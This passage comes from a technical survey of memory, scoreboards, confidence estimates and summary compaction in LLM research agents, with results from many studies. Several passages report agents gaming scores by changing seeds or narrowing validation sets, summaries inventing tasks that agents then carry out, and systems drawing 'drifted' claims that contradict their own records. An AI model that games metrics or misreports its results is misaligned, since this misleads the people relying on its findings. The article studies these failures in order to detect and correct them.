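A rejection therefore has to be reversible. But Quine's argument also applies to the Amazon agent, which could always justify a retry by finding some difference between this run and the last. Recording a rejection achieves little if the agent may reopen it for any reason. The "reopen if" field limits reopening by stating the doubtful assumption in advance, so the agent needs evidence about that assumption before it can try again.

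Software can do part of this automatically. *LLM-ACES* never deletes a fitted equation. After each new experiment it rescores every stored equation on the enlarged data, so one that did badly in round 2 can rank first in round 8. This works when scoring takes little compute and the old data are sound. The contaminated readings would keep lowering the correct rate law's score until somebody removed them.

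Removing them is only part of the repair. If the agent learns in round 40 that batch 6 was contaminated, it has to find every conclusion that used batch 6, which is simple if the entries list their batches but nearly impossible otherwise. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, finds this step missing in two research systems it reviews. One of them, EvoScientist, stores failed directions as well as promising ones, but neither system has been shown to correct later decisions when the finding they were built on is withdrawn.

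### Testing a lesson before storing it

An agent can also look for the limits of a lesson before relying on it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. After each task, the agent proposes up to three lessons. Each states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and which program can check it. For example, one lesson is to set the trip type to "round trip" before searching for flights, but only when the task asks for a round trip.

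The software then runs test tasks with and without the lesson. Eight are tasks where the lesson should help. Sixteen are counterexamples meant to break it, including cases that look similar but need different behaviour. The other sixteen are tasks the agent could already do. The agent stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fails on at most 5% of the counterexamples, and lowers the score on the old tasks by at most 1 point. One failure in sixteen is 6.25%, so the lesson must pass every counterexample.

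If a lesson helps but fails on some counterexamples, the software revises it once. It looks for a narrower condition that keeps the cases where the lesson worked and excludes those where it failed, then tests the new version on a rebuilt set of tasks. If the new version also fails, the agent rejects it. The revision step treats a failed lesson much as version 2 treats the rate law, as something that may hold under conditions nobody has stated yet.

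With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent completed 39.8% of tasks on WebArena, a test of using websites, and 78.8% on AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps. Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes:

| Version | WebArena | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8% | 78.8% |
| No counterexamples | 37.4% | 75.8% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 75.4% |
| An LLM judges the lesson instead of running tests | 36.7% | 74.1% |

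The differences in completed tasks are modest, but without counterexamples, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. In one batch of 380 proposed lessons, the agent stored 104 and rejected 101 others that had helped on the target tasks but failed an average of 23% of the counterexamples. A lesson's success on tasks like the original is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to store.

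None of these tests involved a research loop, where running time would be a problem. Checking one lesson on 40 test tasks, each run with and without the lesson, would take 80 runs. That is nearly seven hours at autoresearch's five minutes per run, and at least a month on Amazon's slower system. A research agent can get some of the benefit from stored data instead. For example, if the rate-law agent refits the saturating law without the reading from batch 6, the curve comes within 0.3 of the other three readings, which shows that the rejection depends largely on one batch.

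The method also has the weakness described at the start of this section. It excludes rejected lessons from the memory that the agent searches, so nothing there stops the agent from proposing a bad lesson again and repeating the same tests.

### When stored rules bring errors back

Storing more lessons can make an agent worse. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent draws a wrong rule from its experience and stores it. The rule shapes its next attempts. The agent then draws new rules from the records of those attempts, and the new rules can contain the same error. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the error from the records or the newer rules.

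The team compared four kinds of memory on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, all in text form, using three models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the team then tested it on tasks it had not trained on. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set, the success rates were:

| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts and their outcomes | 53.5% |
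| Rules drawn from those attempts | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Keeping the records next to the rules didn't undo the damage. A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent stored the guidance after using it. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it.

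These results show that stored rules can hurt, but the evidence that errors lead to more errors is weaker. A rule counted as suspect whenever the agent did worse on tasks where it had retrieved that rule, though those tasks may simply have been harder. In most of the six settings, rules that came from attempts influenced by a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves. In a separate test on 30 AppWorld tasks, deliberately wrong rules lowered success from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task, while correct rules raised it to 40%.

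The experiments also concern general rules, and none of them tested whether an agent repeats a failure because its memory lists it. A research agent's failure log can contain records of outcomes, such as "The saturating law misses by 1.1 at C = 32, batch 6", and rules, such as "Saturating laws don't work for this reaction", which is false in the inhibitor example. The results favour storing the records and working out the rules when the agent needs them. The best-performing memory in the study did this in one of its modes, where the agent read up to five failed attempts at similar tasks, wrote rules about what to avoid, and discarded those rules after the task.

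Screening rules before storing them had mixed results. On the shopping tasks, having GPT-5.5 screen each new rule raised the rules-only agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the team added the screened rules to the agent that normally discards its guidance, that agent's success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

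## Scoreboards and confidence estimates

A list of failures keeps an agent from repeating old experiments, but the agent still has to choose among the remaining candidates. Most research agents do this with a scoreboard, a table of candidate hypotheses or designs and their scores. The agent uses the scoreboard to decide which candidate to build on, what to test next and when to stop.

A scoreboard can be as simple as a spreadsheet file. The coding agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which searches for new kinds of prediction model, uses one as its memory, with each model's name, basic idea and results. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that other agents keep a tree of scored solutions, an archive of scored programs, or the sequence of edits they accepted and reverted.

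### Choosing what to build on

Karpathy's loop uses only the top entry on the scoreboard, since every experiment starts from the best script so far. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) points out that this rule makes the search greedy, meaning the agent accepts only changes that help immediately. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and a greedy agent still did nearly as well as the best one, which searched a tree of solutions. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were rare.

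*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over more candidates. Its agent builds on the candidate ranked *i* out of N on the scoreboard with probability proportional to (N − i + 1)^(1/T). With 20 candidates and T = 1, the best has a 9.5% chance and the worst 0.5%. Lowering T shifts the work towards the top-ranked candidates, and the search becomes greedy as T approaches zero.

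An early experiment in *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025) shows how much the ranking itself contributes. The agent looks for an equation to fit a set of data, with up to 40 attempts of up to 25 turns each. Each attempt starts with a fresh context, to which the software adds the best equations found so far and their errors. The software raises the accuracy goal whenever the agent reaches it, and ends the run early if the error becomes small enough.

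The team tested the agent on 129 synthetic problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. They then removed the store of past equations, or kept it but drew equations from it at random. The table gives the share of problems on which the final equation's predictions were within 1% of the true values, leaving out the worst 5% of predictions:

| Model | Best past equations | Random past equations | No past equations |
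|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.6% | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.1% | 26.4% | 35.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48.3% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Showing the best equations worked best with all three models, and also at a stricter tolerance of 0.1%. Showing random equations was little better than showing none for GPT-OSS and clearly worse for Qwen. So most of the benefit came from the ranking, at least for those two models. Xia and colleagues note that an agent shown only the top equations can't see which ones did badly, so it may try them again.

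The main tests had no added noise, so an equation got the same score every time. Most research scores vary from run to run, which makes the top of the scoreboard less reliable.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose an agent tests 20 designs, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and picks the one with the highest score. Each score includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the highest of the 20 scores exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.87 standard deviations, so the scoreboard shows a leader at about 81.9%. With 100 designs, the excess is about 2.5 standard deviations and the leader appears to reach 82.5%, although every design still has a true accuracy of 80%.

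The inflated score then causes the agent to reject real improvements. If the 21st design has a true accuracy of 81%, a single run has only about a 19% chance of beating 81.87%, so the agent would discard it about four times out of five.

The bias is smaller when the designs differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *d*, a fraction d²/(d² + s²) of the leader's apparent advantage over the average is real. With *d* and *s* both at 1 point, the best of 20 designs appears to be 2.6 points above average, and half of that is luck.

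Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias in models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small, fixed set of questions. They checked the results on 600 other questions.

With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the other questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The size of the gap is less surprising given that an accuracy near 80% has a standard deviation of 10 points when measured on 16 questions and 2.5 points on 256. In a later test, the loop started from an instruction that was already good. Its scores on 16 questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, but the true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and stayed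 the same on the other.

### What to store beside each score

How far a leading score overstates the truth depends on the noise, the number of runs and the number of candidates. The agent can't recover any of these from the score, so the scoreboard has to include them.

A scoreboard should first store the **spread**, the amount by which scores vary when the same design runs again. Without it, the agent can't tell whether a rise from 80% to 81.9% reflects a better design or chance. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs an unchanged baseline with several random seeds (the starting values for a program's random numbers). It counts a later gain as an improvement only if the gain exceeds this variation by a set margin.

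Averaging *r* runs reduces the error to s/√r. If every design in the example gets four runs, the expected excess falls from 1.87 points to 0.93. Rerunning only the leader takes fewer runs, and the new score is right on average because the luck in the first score doesn't carry over. But the agent has to store the new score separately, because averaging the original 81.87% with a fresh 80% gives 80.93%, which is still nearly a point too high.

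The more candidates an agent tries, including those it discards, the larger the margin it needs. *AutoScientists* (2026) immediately accepts a gain of more than twice the spread. For a smaller gain, it requires a second run with a new seed and records candidates that fail this check as near-misses. If the current leader's score is exactly right, an equally good candidate has a 2.3% chance of beating it by more than twice the spread through luck. The chance that at least one candidate does so is 37% among 20 candidates and 90% among 100. An agent that stops as soon as a score passes some target has the same problem.

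The **data split** records which examples produced the score. Repeats reduce noise between runs, but they don't help if the agent chose a design because it suits one set of examples. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from 32 of them. It developed its method on results from six models. Over 34 versions, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

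*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) criticises most automated research systems for using one score both to steer the search and to certify its result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use separate data for each purpose. Their agent trains on 80% of the labelled data, while the software scores candidates on another 10% and uses the last 10% only to choose the final solution. The agent sees neither set of held-out labels. In earlier work they cite, choosing the final solution by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals in data-science competitions by 9 to 13 points. They attribute the overfitting reported in that work to noisy evaluation, not to memorised data, which suggests that repeating evaluations and keeping data splits consistent can remove much of it.

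An agent can also raise its score by changing the seed or narrowing the validation set, as *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns. Its system therefore records each experiment's prediction and outcome on a card that nobody can edit later. For the leader in the example, a scoreboard entry with all of these fields might look like this:

```
Design:           17 (wider layers)
Selection score:  81.9%, 1 run, seed 4, best of 20 designs
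Spread:           1.0 point, from 10 runs of the baseline
Fresh reruns:     80.3%, 79.8% (seeds 5 and 6)
Data:             scored on set A; final set B not yet used
```

These fields make the agent's reports more accurate, but they may not make its search better. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and over whole runs none beat keeping whichever version scored higher. On one task, a standard significance test lost 7.4 points of improvement with one model and 12.3 with another because it rejected too many real gains. Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half scored 1.6 points lower on average, a difference that could be chance.

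An audit did remove the average bias from the reported gain. It scored the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions, which used a tenth of the run's evaluation budget. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points. These results come from instructions and short questions, and may differ for code or laboratory experiments.

### Confidence from repeated refitting

A score measures how well a hypothesis fits, but a research agent also needs to know how firmly the data support it. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) calculates a confidence estimate for this purpose. Its agent chooses its own experiments to discover a hidden law, and it recovered the correct form in 35% of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The agent's memory contains the best equation so far, the forms that experiments have ruled out, and a scoreboard that marks each hypothesis as validated,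 failed or uncertain. It also contains an equation's error against the true law when that error is available, which it would not be in a real laboratory.

The confidence comes from a method called the bootstrap. The software sets aside some measurements for validation. From the rest, it draws a random sample of the same size, in which some measurements appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the law. It does this several times and compares the refitted laws' predictions at the N validation points:

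confidence = 1 − (1/N) · Σ [standard deviation of the predictions at point *i* / (|mean prediction at point *i*| + ε)]

The sum runs over the validation points, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the software limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the refits agree closely, the confidence is near 1.

Take the saturating law from the running example, r = V·C/(K + C). Suppose three refits give V = 9.0 and K = 1.6, V = 10.0 and K = 2.0, and V = 11.5 and K = 2.6. With two validation points, the calculation is:

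| Concentration | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 3.33 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 6.43 | 6.67 | 6.97 | 6.69 | 0.22 | 0.033 |

The average ratio is 0.033, so the confidence in the predictions at these two points is 0.97. The constants are much less certain, with V ranging from 9.0 to 11.5.

The agent uses the confidence estimate to choose what kind of experiment to run next. Below 0.9, it tries to separate the competing hypotheses by favouring experiments where their predictions differ most, as Murphy's agent does. The difference is measured here by the standard deviation of the predictions' logarithms. Above 0.9, the agent treats the leading form as settled and picks experiments that reduce the remaining uncertainty within it, for example about the exact values of V and K. The run continues past 0.9 until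 the experiments are used up.

This order makes sense, since precise constants are of little use if the law is wrong. It depends on the confidence being low while the law's form is still in doubt.

### A stable fit to the wrong law

Suppose the reaction has K = 10 instead of 2, with V still at 10, and the agent has measured only at concentrations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The saturating curve is almost straight in this range, so the line r = 0.96·C comes within 3% of every measurement.

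The line is also very stable. If the measurements have no noise, as in Kabra and colleagues' default tests, the slope lies between 0.952 and 0.990 whichever measurements the software draws. The refits' predictions therefore vary by less than 2%, and the confidence is at least 0.98. But at a concentration of 100, the line predicts a rate of 96, about 11 times the true rate of 9.1.

Adding a validation point at 100 wouldn't help, because the formula compares the refits only with each other, not with the measured rate. Lines through zero differ by the same percentage at every concentration, so the confidence would still be at least 0.98 even though all the refits would be wrong.

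At that level, the agent has already switched to refining the line. If the saturating law is also on its list, the two laws' predictions differ by 0.51 at a concentration of 100 and by 0.002 at 0.5, so an experiment chosen to tell them apart would have exposed the error quickly. While refining, the agent might still try a high concentration, but it would no longer be looking for concentrations where a rival law predicts something different.

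Stability under resampling is evidence that the data determine the line's slope, but not that the reaction follows a line outside the tested range. A summary should give the range with the number, as in "0.98 for C from 0.1 to 0.5", and list any other law that fits equally well in that range. Before the agent relies on the law at a concentration of 100, it needs at least one measurement near 100.

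### Beliefs that the model states

The bootstrap needs an equation to refit, and the Bayesian weights described earlier need a probability for each result under every hypothesis. *EvoSCM* (2026) meets a similar requirement by keeping a population of competing causal models, each explicit enough to make predictions, and revising them after experiments. Hypotheses in ordinary language are harder to score this way, so a common alternative is to ask the LLM how likely each one is.

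Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, put rules around such beliefs. In their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a reason. After a test, it attaches the evidence, notes whether this supports or refutes the hypothesis, and states a new probability. The software enforces the rest:

- The probability can change only when the agent attaches evidence. For computations and analyses, the agent must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid.
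- The status can change to "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and to "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. A hypothesis that the agent can't test further becomes "dormant", with a reason.
- Every change goes into a log that the agent can add to but not overwrite.

The agent worked on questions such as which crystal structure a simulation favours for each compound in a family, and why. In one case it proposed an electronic explanation with a confidence of 0.50 and rejected it at 0.14. It first gave another explanation 0.45, raised the estimate to 0.83 after two tests, and based its final rule partly on the explanation. A person can read these changes in confidence directly from the log.

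Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that made plans but had no protocol, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs, while the agent with the protocol usually updated its beliefs after seeing evidence. This is good evidence that the agent follows its protocol. It provides little evidence on whether the protocol leads to better answers, because the comparison measured the agents' procedure, not the accuracy of their conclusions.

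The rules control when the agent may change its confidence in a hypothesis, but the model still sets the number and judges its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these severely enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, which is above the threshold for support. That could be too high, because a merged hypothesis that makes four independent claims, each 90% likely, is only 66% likely to be true.

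How well the protocol works also depends on the model. On one task, GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached any results as evidence.

### Updating a belief with other findings

Even a carefully estimated belief goes out of date if the agent updates it only after testing that hypothesis. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, studied this in AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for surprising patterns in data. To measure a belief, AutoDiscovery asks an LLM several times whether a hypothesis is definitely false, maybe false, uncertain, maybe true or definitely true. It converts the answers to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averages them. If the average moves by at least 0.3 after the experiment, AutoDiscovery counts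 the result as a surprise and searches for more like it.

The original system ignored earlier discoveries when it elicited the initial belief. Suppose that belief is 0.5 and rises to 0.9 after the experiment, which counts as a surprise. If a related earlier finding would already have raised the initial belief to 0.75, the true shift is only 0.15, and the system is rewarded twice for much the same finding. Neuroscience experts judged that earlier findings were already relevant to 30% of the supposed surprises they reviewed, and social science experts judged the same of 25%.

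Agarwal and colleagues gave the model earlier discoveries before asking for its first belief. Without them, a run of 200 experiments produced about 85 surprises. Showing the model the 25 most similar discoveries reduced that number by a net 31.8, or about 37%. Showing it the entire history reduced the number by 28.2, and using Mem0, a product that extracts and consolidates memories, reduced it by 23.5. Over 800 experiments, the full history used more than eight times as many tokens as the 25 discoveries and still left more surprises.

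Better beliefs alone did not improve the search. When the team changed only the reward, from the old surprise measure to the new one, the system found almost the same number of real surprises. The search improved when the beliefs also affected which hypotheses the system tested. The new version skipped hypotheses whose probability earlier findings had already shifted, removed near-duplicates, and preferred hypotheses unlike the ones it had tried. Over 500 experiments it found 31% more surprises than the original, or 13% more than the original with duplicates removed. The team counted surprises with its own updated measure, which uses the same model and the same 25 discoveries as the filter, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

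Updating also depends on knowing how reliable each piece of evidence is. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested Bayesian updating on a set of long conversations and found it no better than keeping the latest statement. Those conversations rarely included unreliable evidence that contradicted more reliable evidence. On a test that included such conflicts, Bayesian updating did clearly better once the software estimated each statement's reliability from words such as "maybe".

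### One success out of one

A confidence of 0.9 has less evidence behind it after two experiments than after two hundred. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) account for this difference when they estimate how useful a stored lesson is. In their example, success rate alone would rank a lesson that helped in its only trial above one that helped in 97 of 100.

The BEAM system represents the usefulness of a lesson as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over success rates from 0 to 1. If every rate is equally likely at the start, *a* successes and *b* failures give a curve with a mean of (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2). The lesson with one success has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24, while the lesson with 97 successes has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02. BEAM draws a random value from each curve and uses the lessons with the highest draws. Between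 these two, the lesson with one success would have the higher draw about 8% of the time, so BEAM would still test it occasionally.

A lesson can help with one kind of task and harm another, so BEAM uses a small trained model instead of simple counts to predict the two parameters of the curve from the lesson and the current task. To train the model, the software repeats each task with one lesson missing at a time and checks whether the outcome changes.

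On five benchmarks of reasoning and programming, BEAM averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 48.2% without memory and 49.5% for the best rival memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it averaged 54.6%, compared with 48.6% without memory and 52.1% for the best rival. MemRL, a rival that learns a single value for each lesson, scored less than one point above the no-memory baseline with both models. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. With DeepSeek, BEAM led the best rival by three problems out of 60 in mathematics. When Xu and colleagues selected lessons only by their similarity to the task, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they checked.

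In a research loop, rerunning each task with one lesson removed at a time could take a lot of compute. Keeping the counts takes almost none, and a research agent could keep them for both its designs and its lessons.

### When a number becomes "promising"

An LLM that writes a summary may replace a number with a word. If it describes both of the lessons above as "reliable", the agent can no longer rank them or update them properly. After one more failure, the counts give means of 0.50 and 0.95, but nobody can calculate either figure from "reliable". A design described as "promising" might have scored 81.9% once or in ten separate runs, and the judgement might have come from a bootstrap, a test set or the model's own opinion.

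The wording also affects what the agent does. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a false note about a user's access rights and varied only the wording. When the note was a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81% of her requests. When it read "probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none, Llama 3.1 granted 24%, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 granted 40%. Most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement.

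Warnings were also unreliable. In another of Kwon's tests, an agent checked expenses against a remembered budget that was too high. With no warning, the models made the wrong decision about two-thirds of the time. Labelling the figure "unverified" cut the error rate to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference for GPT-4o-mini. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped nearly all the errors, but in the access test it also made the models refuse to decide when the memory was correct.

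These scenarios were small and hand-built, with one important fact each, whereas a research scoreboard has many entries that an agent can compare. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable directory to check the note against, they made no wrong grants and still approved the legitimate requests. The same remedy would still suit a scoreboard, where each score could link to the runs that produced it.

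## Unsupported and missing statements in summaries

A model that writes a summary can add statements that no experiment supports and drop instructions that still apply. These errors can do more damage than replacing a number with a word.

To write a summary, the model has to work out what the experiments have established and what should happen next, both of which may be missing from the transcript. Suppose the rate-law agent compacts its context at round 30, and the summary includes the line "Next: report V to the user". Nobody asked for V. The summariser inferred the request, but the line looks just like the entries that came from measurements, and the agent no longer has the transcript to check it against.

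### What summarisers add

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction. Eighteen include a request for the decisions made, 17 for the remaining work, and 21 for at least one of these.

They then analysed 667 summaries from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, working on AppWorld's everyday-app tasks. They call an entry supported if the output of a tool or app, or the previous summary, establishes it. Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, judged all 26,881 entries:

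| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers (names, dates, file paths) | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Min and Chen warn that these shares are upper bounds, because Jev often misses a source that exists. The overestimate seems large. They had LLM annotators label 300 decisions and to-dos more carefully, and the percentages they report imply that about 18% were unsupported, while Jev would have marked about 45% as unsupported. Half the sample were to-dos, so even if every unsupported entry was a to-do, only about 36% of the to-dos would be unsupported, well below 67.7%.

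Annotators judged 90.6% of the unsupported entries correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones. The few wrong unsupported entries cause trouble because the agent acts on them. Min and Chen set aside nine of 44 failed runs because their reference solutions were faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a summary entry. Tool outputs supported four of those entries, contradicted three, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

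In 15 of the runs, the summary changed the meaning of the task. One user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In five runs, the summary added a deliverable that wasn't part of the task, such as a report on a transaction when no answer was required. The three contradicted entries included a wrong payment total.

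The failures aren't independent, since nine of the 35 came from variants of one task. Counting each type of failure once per task template leaves 19 failures, 15 of which followed a summary entry. A bad entry doesn't always cause a failure. In another example, three runs had the same misleading entry, and one still succeeded.

Deleting the unsupported decisions and to-dos once would not solve the problem. Only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary, but the summariser wrote new ones each time, so every summary had about four.

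### Deleting entries without a source

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, runs after every summary:

1. Software splits the summary into entries, one for each bullet point.
2. For each entry, a keyword search finds the three most relevant passages in the tool outputs that the summary will replace. The software pools the passages for all entries.
3. Jev reads the entries, the pooled passages, the previous summary and the latest interaction. It estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary.
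4. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and keeps the rest word for word. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which also serves as the "previous summary" next time.

The user's instruction doesn't count as a source. It stays in the prompt in full, so the agent loses little when the software deletes a paraphrase of it.

In one task, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing its answer to "no". The agent failed in two of three runs. Jev gave the summary entry for that decision a score of 0.15. With the entry removed, the agent returned to the user's wording and succeeded in all three runs.

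The table gives the average success rate, with the share of tasks solved in all three runs in brackets. OfficeBench is a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Test and model | Full history | Plain summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% (78.6%) | 76.8% (64.3%) | 82.1% (73.2%) |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.3% (73.8%) | 74.8% (55.4%) | 78.0% (62.5%) |
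| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1% (75.8%) | 78.9% (68.4%) | 80.0% (73.7%) |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82.1% (72.6%) | 84.2% (74.7%) | 83.2% (76.8%) |

On AppWorld, pruning recovered nearly three-quarters of the success rate that GPT-5.6 Luna had lost to compaction, and about 30% of what MiniMax-M3 had lost. The differences on OfficeBench are small. The number of tasks MiniMax-M3 solved every time rose by two out of 95, and its average success rate fell slightly.

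The judging cost less than a fifth of a cent per task, but pruning seems to need a separate judge. When the summarising model judged its own entries, the results were worse than with no pruning in three of the four settings. When the same questions were repeated five times, the summarising model's answers changed on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

Min and Chen triggered compaction at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench so that it would happen within these short tasks. When a research agent compacts at 150,000 tokens, the judge has far more evidence to search for each entry, and they did not test whether the judge still works at that scale.

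### Why research needs labels instead

Hypotheses and plans have no source in the environment because the agent generates them. Jev has instructions to reject entries that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. In the rate-law agent's summary at round 30, Jev would probably keep the best law and the rejected laws, because they include numbers from fits. It would probably reject the model's own confidence of 0.8, the plan to measure at 0.1 and 64, an untested idea (such as that the molecules may bind in pairs), and a condition for reopening a rejected law.

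An office agent can usually rebuild its plan from the user's instruction, but a research agent can't recover an idea it had in round 20 from the instruction "Find the rate law." Even in the office and app tests, pruning sometimes removed useful information, such as a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked this out again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs.

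The summary could instead keep every entry and label where it came from:

```
Observed   rate 9.4 at C = 32                      run 16
Observed   exponential fit misses by 0.7 there     run 16, fit log
Inferred   exponential ruled out                   rests on run 16
Inferred   molecules may bind in pairs             no test yet
Planned    measure at C = 64                       proposed in round 30
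```

Software can write the "observed" lines directly from the experiment's output, so the model has no chance to present a guess as a measurement.

Several designs come close to this. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) marks each claim as an observation, an attributed report or a hypothesis. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) stores sourced facts separately from inferred experience that the agent may revise. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends distinguishing raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories.

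No published experiment appears to have compared the same research summary with and without these labels. The nearest test is in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), where one condition shows the model a label on every memory entry but enforces nothing. Those labels mark a different distinction, which is how far to trust whoever supplied the information. The paper's rule for merging entries would also work for the labels discussed here. A merged entry takes the lowest trust level of its parts, so a measurement combined with a guess would become an inference.

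Labels alone may not be enough. In Kwon's expense test, the word "unverified" prevented most errors in one model and none in another. Min and Chen report that another agent system, Hermes, puts an instruction above the whole summary to treat it as "background reference". That instruction applies to measurements and guesses alike.

### Real results, wrong conclusions

The tool outputs did support four of the 29 entries behind the failures Min and Chen reported. Checking entries against the tool outputs does not remove one that cites a real result but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

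*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mismatch "claim drift". A claim has drifted when it no longer matches the source, code or experiment behind it but a system still presents it as supported. Wang, Li and colleagues audited four research systems, including their own, Xcientist, on three tasks: memory for agents, traffic forecasting and neural networks that solve physics equations.

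In one physics run, the AI-Scientist-v2 system concluded that a technique called loss balancing had helped slightly on a one-dimensional heat problem and done harm on two others. Its own records show the reverse (lower errors are better):

| Problem | Error with balancing | Error without |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional heat | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Two-dimensional heat | 1.199 | 1.276 |
| PINNACLE heat | 1.001 | 1.573 |

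The system had swapped the two conditions. An agent that carried this conclusion forward would switch off a technique that had cut the error on the third problem by more than a third. The logs contained every number needed to notice the mistake.

In a subtler case of drift, Xcientist itself credited another form of loss balancing with making training more stable. The evidence was mainly final errors, which measure the result of training, and nobody had defined stability or compared it between runs.

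The audit covered 308 claims about experimental findings. It confirmed a mismatch in 7 and could not verify 59, mostly from the three comparison systems. A wider search then reassessed all 198 unverifiable records in the audit, including those about literature and code. It found support for 135 and a mismatch in 35 (about one in six), and left 28 unresolved. Because the audit compared finished claims with their records, it can't show whether the wording changed during compaction or at some other stage.

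In one of its cases, Xcientist attributed two findings to an earlier paper, but the reviewers could trace the wording only to one of the system's own internal summaries, which they did not count as verification. In source-judged compaction, Min and Chen's judge does accept the previous summary as a source, so an unsupported statement that gets past the judge once counts as supported from then on.

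### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, unlike pruning, can restore what a summary has left out. In one of its examples, an agent was looking for a first name that fitted a set of clues. It had partly verified Tom and still had to check Declan and Brian, but the summary listed only the last two. The agent never went back to Tom, which was the correct answer.

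A summary has to be written before it is clear what the agent will need. Slipstream therefore lets the agent continue with its full context while a second model call writes the summary. The agent takes about two more steps on web searches, and nearly four on coding tasks, before the summary is ready. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that those steps used, and whether it supports the same plan.

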